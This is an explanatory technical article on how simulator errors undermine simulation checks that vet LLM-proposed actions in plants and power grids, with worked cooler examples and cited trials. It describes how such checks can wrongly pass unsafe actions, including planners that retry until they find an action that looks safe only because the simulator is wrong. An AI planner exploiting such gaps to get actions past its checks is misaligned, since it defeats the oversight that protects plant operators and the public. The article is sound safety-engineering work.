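# Simulator-model mismatch when AI plans are checked by simulation in safety-critical systems

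## Simulation checks and the ways a simulator can be wrong

A simulation check is a test that a proposed action must pass before anyone carries it out on a real system. A simulator, which is a program that calculates how the system will behave, predicts the action's outcome, and a rule accepts or rejects the action based on that prediction. The method suits power grids, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and vehicles, where a bad action can cause damage before anyone has time to reverse it. In some recent experiments, an AI system proposes the actions to be checked.

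A simulation check tests an action in a simulator before the real system carries it out. Mismatch is any difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does under the same action. It can make the check pass a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

### Propose, simulate, decide

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe a loop for checking proposed actions in process plants. A language model acts as the planner and proposes an action of a permitted kind. A separate validator copies the plant's current condition into a simulator, applies the action and runs the model forward. If the predicted course meets the criteria, the action goes to the plant. Otherwise, the planner receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, control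 passes to a fallback action or controller that engineers have prepared beforehand. *From Detection to Action* (2026) divides the same work among several software agents, one of which runs the simulation while another judges the result, mostly by fixed rules.

Engineers often write the simulator as an update rule:

x_next = f(x, u, w; θ)

Here x is the state, the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as temperatures, pressures, levels and which pumps are running. The action is u. The outside inputs w include weather, demand and any future faults. The parameters θ are assumed quantities, such as a heat-transfer coefficient. The computer applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches the horizon, which is how far ahead the simulation runs. The safety margin is the distance between a predicted value and the limit it must not cross.

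A digital twin is a simulator kept up to date with data from one particular system. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the US National Academies, which also requires the twin's predictions to inform decisions that affect the physical system.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) works through a full example on a simulated acetone plant, in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. When a fault appears, the planner proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or cutting the feed. Starting from the plant's present state, the twin simulates the next 30 minutes twice, once with the commands and once with no new action. A plan goes ahead if it clears the fault without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new serious alarm. If no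 plan does, the best remaining plan may still go ahead if it improves on doing nothing. Otherwise the plant's ordinary controllers and automatic shutdowns continue alone.

Another configuration in the same study uses the safety margin directly. Pressures and levels have different units, so Vyas and Mercangöz rescale each one. For an upper limit the margin is

(limit − value) ÷ (limit − normal value),

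which equals 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit, and goes negative beyond it. The rule takes the smallest margin of any variable at any point in the half hour. It rejects a plan that crosses a limit, and also one whose smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below the figure for doing nothing.

One of their scenarios shows the kind of mistake a simulation can catch. A drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. A planner without a simulation check lowered the drum's level target, which drew out more liquid, and the plant shut down at about minute 23. With no intervention, it would have run until about minute 46. With the twin in place, the system instead cut throughput and raised a temperature target, and the drum kept enough liquid to avoid a shutdown until the leak ended.

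In twenty fault scenarios where the planner could act every five minutes, the plant stopped nine times without a check and five times with the twin. When the same language model planned under a different protocol with fewer decisions, the plant stopped seven times with or without the twin. Each scenario ran only once per configuration, so small differences mean little. The twin was also an exact clone of the plant, with the same equations and state, which is about as favourable a setting as a simulation check could have. The trials therefore did not measure the effect of mismatch.

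### The standby cooler

A much smaller example makes the arithmetic visible. A planner proposes moving a heat load of 85 kW to a standby cooler. The simulator is a single line:

temperature = 20 °C + load ÷ heat-transfer coefficient

The cooling water is at 20 °C. The coefficient is the number of kilowatts the cooler removes for each degree that the equipment is hotter than the water, nominally 1.00 kW/K (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). The equipment must stay at or below 110 °C. The simulator predicts 20 + 85 = 105 °C, so the action passes with a safety margin of 5 °C.

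Suppose the true coefficient is 0.90. Then 85 ÷ 0.90 is 94.4, and the equipment settles at 114.4 °C, well over the limit.

Nobody has measured this cooler. The figure of 1.00 comes from similar units, whose coefficients vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. A coefficient of 0.90 is therefore two standard deviations low, which is unusual but not extremely rare. The move would be unsafe even with a slightly better cooler, because the equipment reaches 110 °C when the coefficient is 85 ÷ 90, or 0.944, and any lower value takes it over the limit.

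### Where mismatch comes from

The cooler is a case of a wrong parameter. The formula may be sound, and correcting one number in it fixes the prediction.

Structural error is the mismatch that remains under every choice of parameter values, because the simulator leaves out or misstates a mechanism. Operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had trained on a simulator that could not show the water level rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates coolant pressure, while coolant pressure was falling. They faced that combination in the March 1979 accident. Vyas and Mercangöz also point out gaps in their acetone plant model, which omits flooding, in which liquid backs up inside the distillation column. A check that applied the model to a real column could therefore never reject an action for causing a flood.

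A simulator with sound equations can still give a wrong answer if it starts from the wrong state. On 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, the Midwestern grid coordinator MISO depended on two linked programs. Its state estimator estimated the grid's current condition from measurements and a model of which lines were in service. Its contingency analysis then simulated the loss of another line or power station from there. At 14:02 the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touched a tree and tripped, but MISO's model still had it in service. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that an operator wrongly confirmed that the line was on, and that an engineer kept trying to make the model solve with the line in service until about 15:29, when a call to the neighbouring coordinator established that it was out.

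Earlier that day the estimator had failed on a different line, Bloomington–Denois Creek, because the line was out of service and the model had not been updated. Nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have sent the line's status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand, but had switched off the program's five-minute schedule to do so and forgot to switch it back on. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counts both tools as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. These errors were visible because the measured flows differed so much from the model that the estimator gave no usable answer, whereas a model with smaller errors will produce a result that looks normal.

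Such gaps also develop gradually. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023) warn in *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins* that a digital twin and its system may drift out of alignment even under the best practice, and that the state copied into the twin is almost certainly incomplete from the start. Engineers have also found that models of whole power grids failed to reproduce disturbances recorded on the real network.

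A simulator needs a forecast of outside inputs, and that forecast can be wrong even when the rest of the simulation is right. The twin in *OperAItor* assumes that the faults present when a decision is made will persist and that no new ones will occur. In one scenario, the condenser loses cooling at minute 10 and a pump fails at minute 13. Without intervention, the plant shuts down at minute 23.2 if only the first fault occurs and at minute 20.4 if both do. A simulation without intervention that starts between the two faults would therefore predict the shutdown almost three minutes too late, even though its model of the plant is exact.

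The last source is numerical approximation. Computers solve most models by dividing time into steps or an object into small pieces, and the answer depends somewhat on how small these are. The effect is often tiny. When Vyas and Mercangöz reduced their time step to a quarter of its original size, the temperatures they tested moved by about 0.001 K. But the error can also be large enough to matter for safety. The concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea oil and gas platform, failed and sank in 1991, at a cost of about $700 million. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the designers' finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small elements, had underestimated the shear stresses in one part of the cell walls by 47%, so the true stresses were nearly twice the calculated ones. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted the failure, so one fault lay in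 how the computer had solved the equations. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also blames the layout of the steel reinforcement.

When a simulator is too slow, engineers may replace it with a surrogate, a fast model trained on a finite set of the simulator's runs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) treats the surrogate as adding its own error to the simulator's.

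The sources of a mismatch are harder to tell apart in a control room than on paper. If the standby cooler settles at 114.4 °C, the coefficient may be 0.90. But with a coefficient of 1.00, cooling water at 29.4 °C would produce the same reading, and so would a load of 94.4 kW that someone had entered as 85. The difference matters when predicting the next action, because at half the load the low coefficient gives 67.2 °C and the warm water gives 71.9 °C. Chen and colleagues call the attribution a modelling choice, since the same mismatch can reflect uncertain parameters, an inadequate form of model or a poorly learned approximation, and engineers assign it partly according to what they can measure and update.

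### Randomness and ignorance

The standard deviation of 0.05 describes a family of coolers, but this cooler has a single coefficient, and nobody at the plant knows its value. Statisticians call this kind of ignorance epistemic uncertainty. They call real variation from one occasion to the next, such as gusts of wind or fluctuating demand, aleatory uncertainty. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty from hydrology, a surface runoff parameter in a water-quality simulator that has a fixed value nobody knows exactly. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data on wind gusts would help describe their variation, not reduce it.

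The same quantity can be uncertain because of ignorance or because of randomness. Chen and colleagues give the example of a material property, which is a matter of ignorance when one component has a fixed but unknown value, and a matter of randomness when the number represents variation among many components. Similarly, the coefficient varies across the thousand coolers a manufacturer ships, but an operator with one cooler has a single value to find out.

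The difference shows up in a simulation check when the planner repeats an action. If this cooler's coefficient is 0.90, a simulator that uses 1.00 will approve moving the 85 kW load there every time, and the load will overheat the equipment every time. If the coefficient instead varied around 1.00 from day to day, some moves would end above the limit and others below it, and no earlier measurement could entirely remove the doubt about the next one.

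Randomness also makes errors in the simulator harder to detect. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson discuss a digital twin that recommends where to move fire engines to keep response times short. A slow response can still follow a good recommendation, because a fire may break out somewhere the engines can't reach quickly. One bad outcome may be due to a model error or bad luck, and it takes a series of decisions to tell which.

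### Wrong verdicts

A check can fail by false acceptance, passing an action that is unsafe on the real system, or by false rejection, blocking an action that would have been safe. The standby cooler has a true coefficient of 0.90, but the simulator uses 1.00, which gives the following results at different loads.

| Load | Predicted | True | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 70.0 °C | 75.6 °C | 5.6 °C | accepts, correctly |
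| 80 kW | 100.0 °C | 108.9 °C | 8.9 °C | accepts, correctly |
| 85 kW | 105.0 °C | 114.4 °C | 9.4 °C | false acceptance |
| 110 kW | 130.0 °C | 142.2 °C | 12.2 °C | rejects, correctly |

The simulator approves loads up to 90 kW, but the cooler can handle only 81 kW, so the error changes the result of the check only for loads between 81 and 90 kW. The largest error in the table, at 110 kW, does no harm because the predicted and true values are both far over the limit.

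If the true coefficient were 1.10, the check would instead reject some safe loads. The cooler could handle 99 kW, but the check would still reject any load above 90 kW. A load of 95 kW would settle at a safe 106.4 °C, but the simulator would predict 115 °C and the check would block it.

False rejections can be dangerous because, in an emergency, the blocked action may be the one that would have saved the plant. A check that rejected every proposal could therefore still be unsafe, even though it would never commit a false acceptance. In one set of trials, Vyas and Mercangöz replaced the simulator with a second language-model call that reviewed each proposal in words. The plant stopped eleven times in twenty scenarios, compared with nine times with no check. The reviewer had accepted some proposals that preceded shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped. Vyas and Mercangöz counted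 plant stops but did not measure the rate of either error, so the trials show that both errors can happen but not how often.

Average accuracy, the figure that model builders most often report, does not determine either rate. Chen and colleagues note that developers commonly benchmark surrogate models on how well they predict, rather than on how much they contribute to later decisions. A simulator with a smaller average error can still approve more unsafe actions. Suppose two simulators each check the same hundred proposed actions. The first predicts ninety of the temperatures exactly and reads 10 °C too low on the other ten, whose true values lie between 111 and 119 °C. Its average error is 1 °C, and it approves ten unsafe actions. The second reads 3 °C too high every time. Its average error is three times as large, but it approves no unsafe actions and blocks only those safe actions that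 would have come within 3 °C of the limit.

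## Specifying what a proposed action must pass

The check on the standby cooler compares one predicted number, the settled temperature, with one limit. A working plant needs a fuller specification. Engineers must decide which quantities to test, how far ahead to simulate, which faults to assume, how much margin to require, how often the planner may try again, and what the plant does when no proposed action passes. A poor choice on any of these can let a dangerous action through even if the simulator is exact.

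### The terms of the test

A plan cannot be rejected over a quantity that the rules leave out, whatever the simulator predicts for it. *From Detection to Action* therefore tests more than temperatures and levels. A plan must respect the plant's interlocks (automatic conditions that block unsafe commands), bring the plant back within a set time without overshooting too far, and avoid driving valves and pumps faster or more often than they can stand. Vyas and colleagues also reject a plan that restores safe conditions only briefly. For power grids, *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tests the voltage at each junction and the load on each line, and checks that every junction is still connected.

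The simulation horizon has to be long enough for the danger to appear. Suppose the equipment on the standby cooler starts at 60 °C and closes about 63% of the gap to its final temperature every 30 minutes. Suppose also that the simulator uses the true coefficient of 0.90, so there is no mismatch. It predicts 94.4 °C after 30 minutes, so a half-hour check accepts the 85 kW move, even though the equipment passes 110 °C about 75 minutes after the move.

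A longer run also gives errors more time to grow. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which a language model worked out a heater's temperature itself instead of calling a simulator. Its answer was 0.09 K too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 K too high after 30. In a proper solution of the equations, the heater warmed by only about half a degree between those two times.

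The simulation must also include the fault that prompted the action, because a plan that suits a healthy plant may fail on a damaged one. In *From Detection to Action*, the simulation starts from the plant's current readings and a specified fault, such as a clogged pipe or a failing pump. The simulator can only test faults that somebody has modelled beforehand. The trials also assumed that the monitoring software had located the fault correctly, so they did not cover misdiagnosis, which on a real plant would start the simulator from the wrong condition. Grid operators also simulate faults that have not happened yet, as MISO did in its contingency analysis.

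A margin can be a required distance from the limit, or it can come from simulating harsher conditions than engineers expect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use harsher conditions. Their agent tunes the controllers of a machine that pulls a continuous sheet of film between motorised rollers and has to keep its tension steady. New settings must keep the motor torques within limits and perform better in simulation than the current settings. They must also pass a worst-case test:

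max |y(t; θ + Δθ) − y_ref(t)| < δ, over all times t and all ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here y stands for the tensions and speeds, y_ref for their targets, and Δθ for an error in the simulator's parameters. The settings pass only if the tensions and speeds stay within δ of their targets for every parameter error up to size ε.

The number of retries to allow depends mostly on how much time and computation each check takes. Vyas and colleagues recommend allowing only a few retries when every attempt needs a simulation, and suggest stopping even before reaching that limit if the planner keeps failing for the same reason. Each retry also adds risk, because the planner may find an action that looks safe only because the simulator is wrong.

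Designs differ in what they do when the retries run out. *From Detection to Action* switches to a fixed fallback policy. An agent in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) does nothing if its action is rejected. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat a late or failed answer from the language model like a lost message, after which a fast conventional controller keeps its previous settings. But the heater controller that Vyas and Mercangöz built applies the best action it has found, even if none has passed, so its check ranks the proposals but cannot block them all. Keeping the old settings is not always safe either, since the acetone plant with the leaking drum would have shut down without intervention. A fallback must also work from whatever condition the plant is in when it takes over.

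### Symbolic checks and simulated rollouts

Some errors in a proposed action can be detected without simulating the physics. A symbolic check looks for them by comparing the proposal with a stored description of the plant. It checks whether the valve in the proposal exists, whether the plant may move from its present operating state to the proposed one, and whether the right pumps are on for that state. A simulated rollout instead runs the simulator once with the action applied.

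| Proposal | Symbolic check | Simulated rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Open a valve that does not exist | rejects | has nothing to simulate |
| Move the load while the cooler is shut for maintenance | rejects, if the plant records are current | accepts, if the simulator assumes the cooler is running |
| Move 110 kW | accepts | rejects, predicting 130 °C |
| Move 85 kW when the true coefficient is 0.90 | accepts | accepts wrongly, predicting 105 °C |

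Vyas and colleagues describe symbolic checks as taking almost no time, so a planner can make many attempts. A simulation rollout takes most of the time in each attempt, but it can show that a temperature target is out of reach because the cooling valve is already fully open. Many plants need both kinds of check, because a fault may first require a change of operating mode, for which a symbolic check is enough, and then new temperature or flow targets within that mode, which need a simulation. The software has to keep track of which stage it is in, or the planner may try to correct the wrong part of its plan.

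Vyas and Mercangöz tested a purely symbolic check on randomly generated maps of 4 to 25 operating states. A language model proposed a route from a faulty state to normal operation, and a program followed the route and reported any forbidden step. With up to five corrections, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a permitted route. Llama 3.2, a small open model, found one on only 30% of the largest maps. Many of the retries repeated routes the program had already rejected. The maps did not represent a physical process, so a permitted route was correct by definition. On a real plant, the map can be wrong, as MISO's grid model was.

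### From alarm to action

*From Detection to Action* includes a simulated chemical reactor that has to shed the heat its reaction produces. In one scenario, fouling gradually reduces heat transfer to the cooling jacket. The cooling valve opens further to compensate until it is fully open, and the temperature keeps rising.

Monitoring software, which uses no language model, compares the readings with statistics from normal operation and reports the fault. A database query then collects the relevant facts about the plant, including its permitted operating states, its limits and the connections between its equipment. A language model uses these facts to choose a target state, and a second call to the model proposes new targets for the reactor's temperature, liquid level and inflow.

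The simulator runs the reactor forward with the fouling present and the new targets in force. Ordinary code then applies the acceptance rules to the predicted course. Vyas and colleagues write this step as

z = V(x, a, K, M)

where z is the verdict, x the plant's state, a the proposed action, K the stored plant knowledge and M the model. The language model supplies only a. An error in any of the other three goes straight into the verdict, however good the planner is.

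If the plan fails, the validator returns a structured rejection with the limit the plan broke, the size of the violation, and the valve or pump involved. Vyas and colleagues argue that this leads to a workable plan much faster than a rejection without reasons. Another program inserts the reasons into a new prompt, using prepared text where engineers know the usual mistakes and a language model where they do not. After five failed retries, the fallback takes over. In the fouling case, the plan that passed reduced the inflow. The reactor then produced less heat and stayed within its limits, but its output was lower.

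The trials compared two small OpenAI models, both old by now. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini passed all ten runs after about two retries each. GPT-4o-mini passed four, and retries never rescued it. The second test plant was a mixing unit with four tanks, where the model had to choose which pumps and valves to use. Across five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals of 60 and 51 out of 60 include ten further runs.)

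In the reactor trials, a proposal succeeded if it passed the simulated check within the retry limit. Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures, even if the fallback kept the plant running. The success figures therefore measure how well the planner satisfied the check, not how often the check was right. The trials could hardly have tested the check's accuracy, because both plants were Python simulations. The mixing unit imitates a laboratory rig in Hamburg, but the trials did not use the rig. In the reactor software that Vyas and colleagues released, the same program serves as both the plant and the digital twin, so an error in the heat-transfer coefficient would be the same in both. *From Detection to Action* lists calibration during operation and bounds on uncertain quantities among the additions that a plant with real mismatch would require.

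### Tests with a different plant

Li and colleagues tested their checker on a plant that differed from the checker's own simulation. Their abstract mentions a laboratory-scale machine, but the validation used a second simulation in its place, and tests on hardware are future work. The two simulations shared the same equations but had different parameters. The checker used a friction coefficient of 10 and a roller radius of 40 mm, while the simulated machine had a coefficient of 15 and a radius of 35 mm.

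The first controller, which the agent had tuned on the wrong model, missed its tension targets by 2.36 newtons (root mean square). After two rounds of checked adjustments, the error was 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional predictive controller. A planner can therefore improve a controller even when the check uses quite inaccurate parameters. But tracking error is an average, so it does not measure how many of the accepted settings were unsafe. Because the equations were shared, the experiment also included no structural error.

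Vyas and Mercangöz had GPT-3.5 hold the average temperature of two small physical laboratory heaters at a target while a fan blew on one heater to act as a fault. They then repeated the task on a digital twin. The planner had a root-mean-square temperature error of 1.26 degrees and needed 59 retries on the hardware, compared with 1.01 degrees and 19 retries on the twin.

Much of the trouble came from timing. A decision took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters, which stayed on in the meantime, so the temperatures in the prompt were out of date before the model answered. Vyas and Mercangöz avoided this delay on the twin by pausing it while the model worked. The twin was also easier to control in general. A standard feedback controller with no language model had an error of 0.33 degrees on the twin and 1.14 on the hardware, so testing it on the twin alone would have greatly overstated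 its accuracy.

Language-model agents for power grids have so far had the same weakness as those for process plants. In *Grid-Agent*, a planner proposes switch changes, battery use or cuts in demand, and a power-flow solver, which calculates the voltages and flows across a network, tests them on a copy of the grid. If a plan does not help, the software restores the earlier copy and the planner tries again. Four of six language models cleared every violation in every scenario, while the two smallest succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases. Zhang and colleagues ran every trial on standard test networks with up to 69 junctions, and used solver calculations both to check the plans and to score them.

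Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a stricter rule for such agents. The agent may report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed a separate verification. If retries fail, the agent returns a plain failure message. Their agent for diagnosing line and equipment outages repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. The rule stops a language model from inventing a voltage, but it doesn't protect against errors in the solver's data about the grid.

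### Grid2Op's simulate function

Grid2Op is a simulated power grid that the French grid operator RTE developed for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Every five minutes, an agent may change how lines and equipment connect, and it can first check an action by calling a function named simulate. This check differs from the environment by design. Grid2Op's *Observation* page states that an agent should never be able to look into the environment directly. In the first competition, according to the page, simulate applied the action to the last known layout of the grid, using forecasts of demand and generation. The actual demand and generation differed from those forecasts. *HUGO* (2024) describes simulate as predicting the next step with some margin of error.

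*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports on that competition, which used an earlier program and a grid of 14 substations. The forecasts had 5% Gaussian noise. Simulating also took computing time, and an agent scored only if it finished a scenario within 20 minutes.

One agent that survived all ten test scenarios left the grid alone while every line was below 80% of its capacity, and otherwise used the simulate function extensively to test the actions it was considering. Another that survived all ten never called simulate and relied entirely on its training. On a larger set of month-long scenarios, the first agent failed five times and the second failed eleven times. This is only weak evidence for checking actions in simulation, because the agents also differed in their training and in the range of actions they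 used.

Marot and colleagues included a simple agent that looked only one step ahead. It simulated every single action and took the one with the best immediate result, but it tended to get stuck in poor configurations. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* now lists further tools, including a complete forecast environment and one that runs on forecasts from outside the program.

Later agents relied heavily on the check. The agent in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) won both tracks of the 2020 competition. It simulated 100 candidate actions, discarded those that broke the rules, and chose the one with the lowest predicted load on the most heavily loaded line. One track included sudden attacks that disconnected lines, which a forecast of demand and generation could not include. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power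 Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, an agent with no check sometimes lost a whole day because of one bad action. The checked version cancels an action if the simulate function predicts that the highest line load will exceed both its current value and 100% of capacity. An action with a predicted highest load of 99% therefore passes, which leaves almost no margin for forecast error.

Grid2Op is still a simulation, and its checker normally uses the same line equations as its environment. An agent that does well there has coped with wrong forecasts but has not been tested on wrong line data or missing physics.

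### Fixed margins

A check can allow for prediction error by requiring the predicted value to stay a set margin away from the limit. A required margin of 10 °C would have blocked the 85 kW move to the standby cooler, which had a predicted margin of 5 °C. But a margin protects only against errors smaller than the margin, and engineers often choose its size without measuring the error.

An example in the Grid2Op documentation raises all demand and generation by 5% to see whether the grid is "resilient enough". Applying the same test to the cooler raises the load from 85 to 89.25 kW. The simulator predicts 109.25 °C, so the action passes, although the real equipment will reach 114.4 °C even at the original 85 kW. A 5% increase in load is too small to cover a coefficient that is 10% too low.

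The worst-case rule of Li and colleagues has the same gap. With ε set to 0.05, the lowest coefficient in the range is 0.95, the predicted temperature is 109.5 °C, and the cooler passes. With ε set to 0.10, the predicted temperature is 114.4 °C and the cooler fails. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these values of ε.

A fixed margin also protects some actions better than others. With a limit of 110 °C and a margin of 10 °C, an action passes only if the simulator predicts a rise of at most 80 °C above the 20 °C cooling water, while the true rise must stay below 90 °C. The margin therefore covers a coefficient 11% below the assumed value. If the same cooler served equipment with a limit of 60 °C, the predicted and true rises could reach 30 °C and 40 °C, and the same margin would cover a coefficient 25% below the assumed value.

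When the size of the error is known, engineers can calculate the margin. For example, a line might supply a single load that varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 5%, like the noise in the 2019 competition. If the forecast puts the line at 97% of capacity, the chance of an overload is about 27%. To reduce that chance to about 2%, the check should reject any action that puts the line's forecast load above 91% of capacity. Most lines in a real grid serve many loads whose errors partly cancel, so each line would need its own margin.

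The competition organisers knew the noise because they had added it. For the standby cooler, the spread among similar units gives a first idea of how wrong the coefficient may be, but estimating the error from a faulty load meter or a missing term in the formula requires measurements on the cooler itself.

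## Measuring the difference between simulator and system

Engineers measure mismatch with residuals. A residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. For the standby cooler under a load of 50 kW, it is 75.6 − 70.0, or +5.6 °C. The main difficulty is making sure that both values describe the same situation and that the tests cover the situations in which a wrong prediction would change the verdict.

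### From matched runs to a map of residuals

*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (do Amaral and Sofia, 2026) describes a procedure for validating digital twins of wireless networks, and the same procedure would suit most physical systems. Engineers first choose the quantities that matter for the intended use and set an acceptable error for each. For a simulation check, these are the quantities in the acceptance rule, such as the cooler's highest temperature before the horizon rather than its average. The engineers then run the same test on the real system and the simulator, at the same time and for the same duration. Before collecting data, they write down which runs will count as failed, and they apply that rule to both the system and the simulator. They also keep the measurements used to adjust the simulator separate from those used to test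 it, because a simulator usually fits the data it was adjusted to better than it fits new data.

Their own trial shows how much the rule about failed runs can matter. Average packet loss was 8.49% on the real network and 8.50% on the twin, but only after do Amaral and Sofia had dropped five sessions in which the twin lost every packet of one test. With those sessions included, the twin's average would have been 15.0%. They had also measured the two networks in different weeks, and the real network's typical delay varied more than fourfold from day to day, so they could not attribute the remaining differences to the twin alone.

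There is rarely time for staged tests in a working plant, so Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, use logs of its ordinary operation instead. They feed the logged control commands to the simulator and compare the simulated behaviour with the recorded behaviour. The starting state and outside inputs, such as the temperature of the cooling water, must also come from the log. However, a log covers only conditions in which the plant normally runs. It contains no data on a cooler under an 85 kW load if the cooler has never run at that load, and few of the faults that a planner would have to deal with.

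Engineers can plot the residuals against the operating conditions. Suppose they put 20, 40 and 60 kW on the standby cooler, whose true coefficient is 0.90. Ignoring measurement noise, the residuals are 2.2, 4.4 and 6.7 °C, which lie on a straight line that passes through zero at no load. Warm cooling water would have produced the same residual at every load, so it can't be the sole cause. A load meter that reads 10% low is still a possible cause, because it would give exactly the same line. Extending the line to 85 kW gives a residual of 9.4 °C, enough to reverse the verdict, but this assumes that the cooler's behaviour doesn't change between 60 and 85 kW.

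### Bias, spread, tails and timing

The average residual is the bias, and the standard deviation of the residuals is the spread. The root-mean-square error combines them:

(root-mean-square error)² = bias² + spread²

Engineers can correct a steady bias by adding it to the prediction, but they cannot correct scatter whose cause they don't know. The bias and the root-mean-square error also depend on the operating conditions tested. Across the three trial loads on the cooler, the bias is 4.4 °C and the root-mean-square error is 4.8 °C, but at 85 kW the residual is about twice as large as either.

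A check that guards a limit depends on the rare large errors, which these averages can conceal. To measure errors at the extremes, do Amaral and Sofia use the percentile error:

E_p = (Q_p of the twin − Q_p of the real system) ÷ Q_p of the real system

Here Q_p is the value below which p percent of the measurements fall. The median round-trip delay was 22.3 milliseconds on the real network and 22.7 on the twin, an error of under 2%. The 95th percentile was 232.6 milliseconds on the real network and 26.8 on the twin, an error of −88%. A factory that needed every control message answered within 50 milliseconds would have seen little reason to worry from the twin alone. The error at the 95th percentile was structural, because the tool that imposed delays on the twin could not produce the occasional spikes of several seconds that interference causes on real Wi-Fi.

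Errors can also be concentrated in one part of the operating range. Suppose engineers collect a hundred matched cases from equipment with a 110 °C limit and sort them by predicted temperature.

| Predicted temperature | Cases | Average size of residual | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 °C | 70 | 0.5 °C | 0 |
| 90 to 100 °C | 15 | 1.0 °C | 0 |
| 100 to 110 °C | 10 | 6.0 °C | 4 |
| Above 110 °C | 5 | 3.0 °C | 0 (check rejects all) |
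| All | 100 | 1.25 °C | 4 |

The average error was only 1.25 °C, but the check wrongly accepted four of the ten actions with predicted temperatures less than 10 °C below the limit. If a planner mostly proposes heavy loads, because those are the useful ones, most of its proposals will fall in that range, and the check will wrongly accept nearer 40% of its proposals than 4%. Extra tests are therefore most useful close to the limit, as far as engineers can run them there safely.

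Many checks cover behavior over time, so engineers also need a way to measure the distance between the simulator's curve and the system's. The simplest method compares the two curves moment by moment. Dynamic time warping instead stretches and squeezes the time axis until the curves line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. Mertens and Denil note that this suits a production line, where the number of finished parts matters more than the exact minute, but they avoid it for physical motion.

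In the cooler example, the simulator with the true coefficient predicted 94.4 °C half an hour after the 85 kW move. If the real equipment heats up faster, closing 63% of the gap to its final temperature in 20 minutes instead of 30, it reaches 102.3 °C after half an hour and passes 110 °C after about 50 minutes instead of 75. Time warping would find almost no difference between the two curves, although operators would have 25 minutes less to react.

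It is hard to predict which measure will reveal a given fault. Mertens and Denil tested several on a miniature harbour crane about 70 cm wide. They ran it normally ten times and took the largest value of each measure as its alarm threshold. They then imitated worn bearings by giving the simulator a higher top speed than the crane could reach. The root-mean-square error in the cart's speed passed its threshold when the simulated top speed was 5% too high, but the error in the load's swing did so only at 15%. Another measure, which divides each residual by the simulator's own standard deviation and combines the results into one total, stayed near or below its threshold even for large faults. Every measure had responded well in an earlier study, which was done entirely in simulation and used a wrong rope length as the fault. Mertens and Denil suspect that raising the simulated speed also changed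 the path the crane followed, so part of the failure may be due to how they imitated the fault.

### Why operating logs mislead

Logs are plentiful and easy to collect, but the actions in them are not a random sample, because operators chose each one for a reason that the log may not include.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with old pads into a skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, so those with old pads avoid braking hard. The log records the braking but not the age of the pads, so hard braking appears to work well. A digital twin that models only new pads will match the log and appear accurate, while a twin that correctly predicts skids on old pads will appear wrong. If a planner relies on the first twin and orders hard braking in every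 car, the cars with old pads will skid. Statisticians call the age of the pads an unmeasured confounder, because it affects both the action and the outcome and is missing from the data.

The same thing can happen in a plant. If operators send heavy loads to an old cooler only in the weeks after a cleaning, the log will contain only successful moves.

Cornish and colleagues count a twin as correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones would have if somebody imposed those actions. They show that if the operators sometimes acted differently, no amount of logged data can establish this without further assumptions, because the log does not contain what would have happened had they taken the actions in question. Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing actions at random, as in a medical trial. The problem also does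 not arise if the recorded history and the action completely determine what happens next. That may be reasonable for some well-instrumented equipment, but not for a cooler with unmeasured fouling.

Although logs cannot confirm a twin, they can refute one. The method builds on a bound that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Let p be the share of comparable occasions on which operators took the action, and m the average outcome on those occasions. For the rest, assume first the lowest possible outcome and then the highest:

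p·m + (1 − p)·lowest ≤ true average ≤ p·m + (1 − p)·highest

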